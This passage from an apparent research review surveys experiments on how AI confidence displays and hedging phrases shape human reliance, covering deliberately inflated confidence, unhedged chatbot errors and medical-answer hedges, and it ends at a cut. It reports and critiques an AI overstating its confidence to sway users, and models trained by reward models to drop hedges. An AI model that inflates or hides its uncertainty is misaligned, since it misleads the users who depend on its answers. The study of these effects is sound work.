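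Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in the public dataset behind the inflation study, using 15,063 predictions from 471 people in the US who were told that the advice was 80% accurate. The cities task had only one violation of alignment between groups of cases, and the census task had the most severe ones. After advice, people's final confidence separated the two outcomes better than the AI's confidence did on the cities task, but not on the other three. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because the four tasks also differ in subject and difficulty. The researchers advise caution because they did not vary alignment within a single task.

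They did so in a later experiment with 703 people, reported in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate, could revise their guess, and learned the colour. Each player won or lost a point in each of 24 rounds and earned a bonus of 12 pence per point.

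Three groups of about 100 players used the same perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, the sample tended to show too few red cards when the pile had more than the AI's estimate implied, and too many when it had fewer. Players' impressions were therefore misleading in the cases where they could have added information to the AI's estimate. One of the other groups saw a fair sample, and the other saw one with the opposite bias.

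Among players whose first guess was not the better bet, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to it than those in the poorly aligned group. The evidence for this difference is strong, but the three groups saw different cards, so they differed in what they knew as well as in alignment. A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because its players saw the same kinds of samples as the poorly aligned group. For this group, the researchers adjusted the AI's confidence by multicalibration, using data from 302 other players. The adjustment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of final guesses that were the better bet by only 2 percentage points. The researchers expect a more thorough adjustment to have a larger effect, but they have not yet tested one.

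The best accuracy a rational player could have reached also barely differed between the groups, while players' actual accuracy differed more. The limit described in the 2023 proof therefore can't explain most of the benefit. Alignment may instead make an AI easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much a user loses while learning when to trust the AI.

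If a user has four levels of confidence and an AI has 12, the user must generally learn the right decision for each of 48 combinations. With perfect alignment, the user needs only four cut-offs, one for each of their levels, and the AI's number of levels no longer affects the bound on the loss. In simulations using data from the card game and the earlier tasks, assuming alignment still helped learning when alignment was only approximate. This result holds only if the user finds out what happened after each decision, which participants in the inflation study never did.

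### Misled users, and users who learn

The most direct objection to inflated confidence is that it deceives people. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI could mislead its users. They present the experiment as a reason to study how people read confidence, and describe the methods as "not currently suitable for practical use". In an earlier version of the abstract they claimed to demonstrate the benefit, but in the NeurIPS version they describe an initial exploration that suggests it. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* notes that the benefit appears only under certain conditions. Its title is misleading, because the AI's answers were no worse and only its stated confidence changed.

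Inflating the AI's confidence may also stop working over time. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that users would not change during the study, but acknowledge that people may adapt to an AI. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports such a change among people judging whether an overconfident AI was right. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in early trials but only 19% in late ones, while still recognising 92% of its right answers. If the user who demands 95% confidence learns that a displayed 100% really means 90%, they may go back to ignoring the AI. Users could also come to distrust the AI as a whole, as people did after reading Li and colleagues' warning about the scores.

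One honest alternative to inflating the AI's confidence is to tell people how accurate it is on the task at hand, which the inflation study did not do for art and cities. Another is to help people judge their own confidence better, as the training in Ma and colleagues' experiment did. Neither experiment compared these approaches with inflation, so there is no evidence yet on which would be most helpful to users who discount the AI's advice.

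### Which users gain and which lose

The same inflation can help one user and harm another. In the worked example, suppose that the AI's weaker answers start barely above 50%. With a = 1 and b = 1, the stronger answers appear at 96% and the weaker ones at about 73%. The user who demands 95% becomes more accurate, going from 65% to 77.5%. The user who switches above 65% now copies everything and falls from 77.5% to 70%. If an AI serves a mixture of these two types, inflation raises their average accuracy only if more than three in eight are of the demanding type. At b = 3 the weaker answers also appear above 95%, so the demanding user copies everything too, and both types score 70%.

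Overstatement is therefore most likely to help when the AI is much more accurate than its users, the users ignore much of its advice, and they don't get enough feedback to notice that its confidence is inflated. The art task met all three conditions. Li and colleagues' city-photo task didn't meet the first, because their AI was barely better than the people it advised. When the AI and a user disagreed and one of them was right, the AI would have been right only about 56% of the time, by the estimate used in the table of tasks, so persuading users to switch more often could gain little. Overstatement also leads users to abandon right answers on questions the AI misses, as confident errors did in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles. The AI missed only about three of the 32 questions on the art task, while it missed seven on sarcasm and census.

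Honest confidence is better when users are nearly as good as the AI, know which questions they can answer, or are already quick to follow the AI. It is also safer when a developer does not know which kind of user will see the answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts. A confident error also does far more harm in a diagnosis than in dating a painting.

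## Chatbot answers that are wrong and carry no hedge

Vodrahalli and colleagues could inflate their AI's confidence because the screen showed it as a mark on a slider. Chatbots usually don't display their confidence, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. The wording is a poor guide, since three-quarters of the wrong answers in a 2026 test of five models carried no hedge. People treat an unhedged answer much as they treat one that begins "I'm certain", and they overestimate how often chatbots are right. It is less clear how much of their overreliance comes from the tone of the answers.

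### How often models hedge their errors

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The researchers never asked the models how sure they were, so any hedging was unprompted.

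The published percentages correspond to these counts, which leave out replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer:

| Answers | Number | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 200 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Unhedged | 969 | 390 | 40.2% |
| All | 1,169 | 518 | 44.3% |

Of the 518 wrong answers, 390 (75.3%) were unhedged. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong, but the models hedged too rarely for this to help much. Someone who rejected every hedged answer would avoid a quarter of the errors and lose 11% of the right answers. The answers they kept would be right 59.8% of the time, compared with 55.7% for all answers. Hedges separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.56, close to the 0.53 for the confidence labels in Fregosi and colleagues' logic puzzles.

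The incomplete questions did not inflate the 75.3%, since about 78% of wrong answers to complete questions were unhedged. Removing information raised the share of attempted answers that were wrong from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they answered one, they mentioned the missing information or stated what they had assumed only 5.7% of the time.

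The count of unhedged errors is a little too high because it includes some answers that expressed mild doubt. Raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedged and "definitely" as assertive, and their middle category combined plain statements with mild qualifiers such as "likely". Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, so the typical unhedged error was a plain statement.

The models were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Many questions were unusually hard, and 14 referred to answer options that the models could not see, so the overall error rate is higher than users would normally see. On ordinary trivia, the models got 18.4% of complete questions wrong. The two raters agreed only moderately about hedging at first, then perfectly after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

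Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and the few results for such models come from a different kind of test. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and four other models to give a confidence figure with each answer to 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 was right 82% to 84% of the time, and its stated confidence was slightly lower. But when the researchers replaced the correct option with one for insufficient information, some of the five models still chose a wrong option with high confidence. These figures are also weak evidence of how confidently a model words its answers when users don't ask for a figure.

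*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. When the models were asked a question with no further instructions, no more than 5% of their answers expressed confidence or doubt. When prompted to give a level of certainty or to reason step by step, the models used confident phrases in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. On average, 47% of the answers with confident phrases were wrong.

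Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Base models, which lack this training, used more hedges than confident phrases, while the trained models did the reverse. The training uses a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices and then scores new answers in their place. One reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In its training data, people showed only a slight dislike of hedges, which appeared in 5.0% of the texts they rejected and 4.5% of those they chose.

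### An answer without a hedge reads as a confident one

Zhou and colleagues then tested how people respond to the phrases. They gave 25 people in the United States 106 questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin. Participants chose whether to use Marvin's answer or look it up themselves later. They chose Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened with either a confident phrase such as "I'm certain it's" or a plain one such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it opened with a hedge.

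This matters because most of the errors Sadi and colleagues counted were plain statements. People can believe a model that doesn't claim certainty, since they seem to assume it would have mentioned any doubt. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of wording. Participants saw no answer and were unlikely to know the capitals, so they had little to go on except the opening phrase. They also gave up nothing by looking the answer up.

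In a second set of experiments, three new groups of 25 people saw Marvin's full answers to 50 questions and learned after each one whether he was right. They gained a point for using a right answer, lost one for using a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking up the answer instead. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. For one group, he always used confident phrases for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. For the other two, the wording was misleading in five of the first 20 answers and in none of the last 30.

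| Marvin's wording | Good decisions, first 20 questions | Good decisions, last 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always matched the answer | 97% over all 50 questions | 97% over all 50 questions |
| Five confident wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

In this experiment, a good decision meant using the AI's answer when it was right or looking the answer up when it was wrong. Hedged right answers harmed these decisions more at first than confident wrong answers did, but people recovered fully. Confident wrong answers had a lasting effect, as they did in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. In that game, the confident errors also lowered the AI's accuracy, which could itself explain the loss of trust. Marvin, the AI in this experiment, had its accuracy fixed at half, so the experiment is better evidence that misplaced confidence does lasting damage.

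The group that saw confident errors used 73% of the wrong answers that had confident wording. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, and by the usual measure it is, but the participants had little reason to behave differently. In the first 20 questions, two-thirds of Marvin's confident answers were right, which is consistent with ten right and five wrong. Using all 15 would have earned five points and led to good decisions on 75% of the questions. Participants made good decisions on 76%, about as well as they could do given the wording.

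The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. This makes the participants as a group look more skilful than they were. It may also have removed some of the people whom the confident errors misled most, in which case the real harm was larger than the table shows.

### Confident phrases in four languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the first Marvin experiment with 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom were also fluent in English. Each person judged 30 openings in English and 30 in the other language, so the study compares the same people's responses across languages.

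The researchers also measured how often models were wrong when they used confident phrases. They gave GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 about 7,500 exam questions in each language, with ten examples of how to add a phrase of confidence or doubt. They then multiplied people's reliance on confident phrases by the model's error rate to get what they call overreliance risk, the chance that a person accepts a wrong answer when the model sounds sure.

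| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident phrase | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used one | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Weaker models carry more risk. For the smallest one, Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

Hedging is common in Japanese, and the models followed that habit. In GPT-4o's Japanese answers, 59% of the phrases were hedges. But participants relied more on Japanese phrases of every strength, including hedges, than on English ones. If hedging is ordinary politeness, readers can learn little from a hedge about whether the answer is right. Getting models to hedge more often may therefore do less good in some languages than in others.

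The risk figures are estimates, because nobody in the study accepted or rejected a wrong answer. They combine people's reliance on the openings of answers to geography questions with models' error rates on exam questions in geography and many other subjects. The figures also apply only to answers with a confident phrase, which models seldom use unless prompted. Even with ten examples to copy, GPT-4o produced a phrase in the required form in only 29% of its English answers, and Rathi and colleagues left the rest out of their analysis. Their participants relied on plain statements even more than on confident phrases, so the usual plain chatbot answer may be riskier than the ones they counted.

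English speakers relied on confident phrases nearly 90% of the time in the earlier experiment, compared with 66% in this one. The two experiments used different phrases and different participants, and the gap shows how much such percentages depend on the details of a study.

### What people believe the AI knows

The phrase experiments used very short answers, whereas chatbots usually explain theirs. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) used real explanations and compared how accurate people thought a model was with how accurate it actually was. Across its two main experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

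The researchers also measured the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For short-answer trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They chose questions that covered the whole range of internal confidence.

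In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' normal explanations. The table compares the models' internal confidence with people's estimates. It also includes a simulation of what people would have estimated if the wording had matched that confidence.

| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | People, normal explanations | People, matched wording (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
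| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations could barely tell which answers were right. On the multiple-choice questions, people's estimates were miscalibrated mostly because they overestimated the model. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

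Choosing questions across the whole range of confidence made the models look less accurate than they normally are, which could have made people seem too trusting. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger set of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, and participants had no way of knowing that the experiment's questions were harder for it. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and people's estimates for it had the largest calibration error.

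#### Changing the wording and the length

In the second experiment, with 179 new participants, the models wrote explanations that were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", each at three lengths. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

With all three models, people rated answers marked "not sure" as least likely to be right and answers marked "sure" as most likely. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the confidence phrase alone, a difference too small to count as real. A long, fluent explanation can therefore make an answer seem more reliable even if the model expresses no more confidence in it.

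The longer "not sure" versions contained reasons for doubt as well as a hedge, because the researchers asked the models to explain why they were not sure. In one example the model doubted the right answer, gave a faulty reason and then named a different option as correct. Readers may have responded to such arguments as well as to the hedge. The shortest versions avoid this problem. A smaller experiment with 81 people avoided most of it by having the models rewrite their normal explanations in a more or less certain tone, and its results were similar.

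Steyvers and colleagues produced the last column of the table by keeping only the responses in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so no participant saw matching explanations throughout. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match for internal confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for 65% to 75%, and "sure" for anything higher. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the gains look larger than they would be with new participants. Averaged over every cut-off they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, which is still better than the 0.589 for normal explanations.

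#### Better judgment without better answers

On multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. They were right on 51% of questions with GPT-3.5, compared with 52% for the model alone, and on 45% with PaLM 2, compared with 47%. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

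Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people tell which answers to doubt, but it did not improve their own answers because they had nothing better to replace the doubtful ones with. Li and Steyvers' theory predicts this for users who know nothing about the subject. A hedge can raise the accuracy of the user and AI together only if the user knows something the AI doesn't or can check elsewhere, and neither was true of the participants. Outside an experiment, people can look up a doubtful answer, so Steyvers and colleagues' result doesn't show that wording that matches the model's confidence is useless to them.

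### How far people follow wrong answers

Two studies from 2026 measured how far people follow wrong advice on questions they answer themselves. Neither varied the advice's stated confidence, so they don't show how much its tone contributes.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The researchers varied whether the AI's answers were right. In one experiment, with 359 people, participants followed the AI's wrong answers 79.8% of the time and its right answers 92.7% of the time.

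Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's output with little scrutiny. The effect held under time pressure and when participants had an incentive to be right. People who trusted AI more, got less enjoyment from thinking or scored lower on reasoning ability were more likely to accept the AI's answers.

The 13-point gap between wrong and right answers shows that participants noticed some errors, but not many. The 79.8% may overstate the AI's influence, because these puzzles tempt people towards a particular wrong answer. If the AI gave that answer, some participants would have chosen it anyway. The stricter counts in answer-first designs avoid this problem by including only people who changed their minds.

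Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested people on questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong. With the AI's advice, people's accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Few people still declined to answer, so the advice seems to have removed some useful caution as well. Because of how the questions were chosen, the results don't show whether the AI helps or harms people on an ordinary mix of questions.

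The tone of the answers could explain much or little of these results. In the first Marvin experiment, a hedge cut reliance from about 90% to about 10%, but participants had little to go on except the wording and could look the answer up without penalty. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants lowered their estimates when the AI sounded unsure, but accuracy stayed the same because they had no better answer. The reflection puzzles fall in between, since people can often solve them with more thought. A hedge might prompt that thought, or people might copy the answer anyway. Finding out requires showing people the same answers with and without a hedge, as researchers have done with medical questions.

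## Hedging words in answers to medical questions

Hedges made people more accurate in an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024), in which an AI search engine got half of its medical answers wrong. People who saw "I'm not sure, but" or a similar phrase on half of the answers got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong answers. Because the AI was wrong so often, people had good reason to doubt it, so the experiment is better evidence about the harm of unhedged errors than about the effects of too much hedging.

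### Eight questions and four wrong answers

In September 2023, 656 people in the United States completed the study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Kim and colleagues removed 252 of them, mostly for failing checks that screened out bots and careless participants. The remaining 404 answered the same eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether an adult who has not had chickenpox can get shingles. They could use any other source, including the internet.

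Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. After the exclusions, 114 people had no AI, and 104 saw the AI's answers without hedges. Another 92 saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and 94 saw impersonal ones, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and included links to sources. The researchers chose eight questions, four that Copilot had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly. In the two hedging groups, four of the eight answers, chosen at random, had a hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

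The researchers did not ask participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer, because they expected few people to know the answers. They measured agreement, the share of final answers that matched the AI's. People sometimes reach the same answer without help, and participants with no AI matched its answer 58% of the time.

The hedge also replaced the answer's opening "Yes" or "No". One question asked whether deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, is a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella. The unhedged answer was "Yes", followed by a statement that the clot is a serious side effect. The hedged answer dropped the "Yes" and kept the statement. Because a serious side effect need not be common, the hedged version made it easier to reach the correct answer, which was no. Part of the effect of hedging may therefore come from the missing "Yes" or "No".

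### Effects on agreement, searching, time and accuracy

| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges on half | Impersonal hedges on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to rely on the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Said they used the AI's answer | – | 77.3% | 64.8% | 72.3% |
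| Said they searched the internet | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Compared with people who saw no hedges, the first-person group agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in it, was less willing to rely on it and was more accurate, all by statistically significant margins. The impersonal group did not differ significantly from the unhedged group on any of these measures. The three groups with an AI did not differ significantly in time or in their use of sources.

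Having the AI changed people's behaviour more than the hedges did. Nearly everyone without the AI searched the internet, but only about a fifth of people who got unhedged answers did. People without the AI were also faster and more accurate, although a more accurate AI would probably have removed their advantage in accuracy.

The figures are a statistical model's estimates for a typical participant and question, and raw averages can be quite different. For example, the model's estimates for clicks on the AI's links are between 3% and 7% for the three groups, but the raw averages are between 31% and 35%.

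Within the hedging groups, people were more cautious about hedged answers. In the first-person group, the share who said they used the AI's answer fell from 73.2% on unhedged answers to 57.4% on hedged ones, and the share who searched the internet rose from 23.0% to 34.1%. Agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, but this drop was not statistically significant. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9%, and people spent about 23 seconds longer on hedged answers. About nine in ten people in each group reported noticing the hedges.

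### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Kim and colleagues also analysed the AI's right and wrong answers separately. They report people's accuracy, but overreliance and underreliance can be calculated from it because the questions had only two possible answers.

| | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same or opposite answer without seeing it) | 35.3% | 22.1% |
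| AI without hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Averaged over hedged and unhedged answers, the first-person group accepted about 52% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 67% for the group that saw no hedges. It also rejected fewer right answers, about 9% compared with 11.5%. Reduced overreliance therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy. Overreliance was still high, since people with no AI got these questions wrong only 35% of the time.

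People rejected right answers more often when those answers contained a hedge. In the first-person group, they rejected 10.8% of right answers with a hedge and 7.8% of those without one. In the impersonal group, the figures were 16.9% and 5.2%. The researchers had not planned this exploratory analysis in advance, and it is based on only four right answers and four wrong ones.

Most of the first-person group's gain also appeared on unhedged answers. The group was 75.7% accurate on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made people check the others more carefully. The impersonal group showed no such effect on wrong answers, since it accepted unhedged errors as often as the group that saw no hedges.

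The exclusions may have contributed too. Kim and colleagues removed people whose written replies were off-topic or copied. People with no AI answered two questions in writing, the unhedged group answered three, and the hedging groups answered four, including one about why the AI expressed uncertainty. Careless participants were therefore more likely to be caught in the hedging groups, which ended up the smallest. If about ten more careless people stayed in the unhedged group and scored 50%, they would have lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points, a small part of the 8.9-point difference.

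### First-person and impersonal wording

The evidence is mixed for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges had stronger effects than impersonal ones. When they compared the two hedging groups directly, only willingness to rely on the AI differed significantly. On individual answers, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 13.8 points, compared with 6.1 for a first-person hedge.

People explained first-person and impersonal hedges differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). This may be why first-person hedges made people less willing to rely on the AI, although the two groups' ratings of its competence and honesty did not differ significantly.

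### When a hedge costs more than it saves

The AI's answers in this experiment had a 50% chance of being right, so "I'm not sure" described them fairly and a plain "Yes" overstated them. The hedges made the AI less overconfident without making it underconfident, although they did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. An underconfident AI would use the same hedges on answers that are usually right.

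The figures for individual answers give a rough idea of what would happen then. A first-person hedge lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and raised the rejection of right ones by 3.0. An impersonal hedge changed them by 15.2 and 11.7 points. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, adding a hedge to its answers at random would change users' accuracy on those answers as follows:

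| AI's accuracy | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |
| 75% | about 0 | −5.0 points |
| 90% | −1.9 points | −9.0 points |

By this estimate, a first-person hedge stops helping once the AI is right about 74% of the time, and an impersonal one at about 57%. The estimate leaves out the extra care that first-person hedges seem to have prompted on other answers. It also assumes that people would keep responding to hedges even if most proved unnecessary. The experiment couldn't test this assumption because participants in the medical study never learned whether an answer was right.

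### Low, medium and high doubt in a word game

Xu, Song and Lee compared amounts of hedging in a 2025 study with 156 people. Participants played Codenames with help from a simulated language model. In this game, players guess which words on a grid a one-word clue refers to. The model's wording expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, and each participant saw only one of these levels.

Trust, satisfaction and performance were higher when the AI expressed medium uncertainty than when it expressed low or high uncertainty, whether or not it was accurate. In interviews or comments, participants also noticed differences in the AI's uncertainty at different levels of accuracy that the ratings did not capture. Xu, Song and Lee recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty but prioritize accuracy, especially for difficult tasks or weak models.

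The heaviest hedging therefore did worse than moderate hedging. The researchers' summary doesn't rank high uncertainty against low or give scores for each level, so it is unclear whether the heaviest hedging did worst or how much moderate hedging helped.

Surprisingly, moderately uncertain wording was best at every level of accuracy. If people benefited because the wording matched how often the AI was right, low uncertainty should have been best with an accurate AI and high uncertainty with an inaccurate one. Moderate wording may have sounded more reasonable, or it may have encouraged players to think about a suggestion without dismissing it. Players could also judge for themselves whether a suggested word fit the clue, which is harder to do with the answer to an obscure medical question.

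### One phrase, different probabilities

A percentage gives the chance that an answer is right, but readers have to translate a phrase into a chance themselves. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time when it writes "likely". A reader who takes the word to mean 55% will underestimate the chance that the answer is right, and one who takes it to mean 85% will overestimate it. The AI is therefore underconfident for the first reader and overconfident for the second. If each reader is right 65% of the time without the AI, like the user in the worked example, the first will reject the answer and the second will accept it.

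Readers respond differently to the same hedge. In the first Marvin experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 52% of participants relied on an answer that opened with "I'm pretty sure it's". Participants may have interpreted the phrase differently or wanted different levels of certainty before relying on an answer. In either case, a developer can't choose one phrase that suits everyone. Small changes in wording also mattered, since 68% relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 80% on "I'm pretty certain it's".

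Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared what phrases mean to people with how a model uses them. They combined four earlier studies of people, published between 1967 and 2022, into a list of 115 phrases with an average probability for each. They then gave GPT-4o a list of such phrases to use in its answers, recorded which answers were right, and fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers predicted correctness as well as possible. The table shows some of the results for a set of science questions.

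| Phrase | People's average reading | Figure fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The right-hand column reflects how reliable GPT-4o's answers were when it used each phrase. Duan and colleagues describe it as the confidence that GPT-4o expresses with the phrase, but they did not ask the model what it meant by "very likely". The measure is close to marker confidence, which *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model's accuracy on the answers in which it uses a given phrase.

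The fitted figures are probably not probabilities either. All 11 that the paper prints for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31, for example), and they range from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Ranks or rescaled scores would produce that pattern. The 0.000 for "likely" may therefore mean only that it was the least reliable phrase GPT-4o used, not that every answer containing it was wrong. The gap between 0.853 and 0.355 does not measure how far readers would be misled.

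People read "very likely" as much stronger than "I think", but GPT-4o's answers with "I think" seem to have been more reliable. A reader who takes the words at face value would then trust the less reliable answers more. Something like this happened on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where people's average readings of the phrases separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.41, worse than chance. However, the readings did better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set that the researchers tried first, so the ordinary meanings of the phrases usually carry some information about whether a model's answer is right.

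The averages of people's readings are also rough. The four studies used different scales, and the combined table gives "I think" 0.63 but "think" 0.49. Averages also don't show how readers differ, and Duan and colleagues note that readings vary with subject and culture.

Readers must also work out which claim a hedge applies to. One medical question asked whether US regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before they approved it for a sinus condition, which they did. The hedged answer expressed doubt about the date of the sinus approval, then falsely stated in a separate, unhedged sentence that the asthma approval came later. The problem is probably worse in longer answers. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to mark doubtful passages in long AI-written texts, and found that they struggled to decide how much to mark. People who lacked background knowledge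 often felt unsure about the whole text and could not point to particular claims.

The situation can affect how much people rely on a hedged answer more than the wording of the hedge does. In the first Marvin experiment, where people had little but the wording to go on, only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". In the medical study, people agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge, but they saw a full explanation with sources and had to choose yes or no, and some would have given the same answer as the AI anyway. A chatbot user who gets a hedge followed by a fluent paragraph is in a situation more like the one in the medical study.

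### Newer models and more experienced users

The researchers wrote the medical study's hedges themselves, so the results depend more on how people read hedges than on what Copilot could do in 2023. Readers may have changed since then. Participants reported using chatbots only a few times a month on average, and people who use them daily may have learned to ignore stock phrases of doubt or take them more seriously. No repeat of the experiment with answers from a 2026 model has turned up. If newer systems get more of these questions right, hedges placed at random would do less good and more harm.

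There is more evidence about how newer models use hedges than about how users respond to them. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of models in *MetaFaith* and found that they largely fail to match their wording to their own uncertainty. In their 2026 test, Sadi and colleagues found that most wrong answers still carry no hedge. The newest model in the phrase comparison was DeepSeek-V3.1, from 2025. Phrase values fitted to one model worked fairly well for the others on the science questions, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.72, so models seem to use these phrases in broadly similar ways. However, those models had been told to express uncertainty, an instruction chatbot users seldom give.

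## Hedges placed only on errors and hedges the model places itself

Kim and colleagues put hedges on randomly chosen medical answers, so a hedge gave no clue to which answers were wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested two other placements. When the researchers hedged only wrong answers, people accepted far fewer of those answers and nearly as many right ones as before. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, the hedges led people to reject about as many right answers as wrong ones. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the results imply that hedging helps only when at least about 70% of the hedges fall on errors.

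### A puzzle with 24 similar pieces

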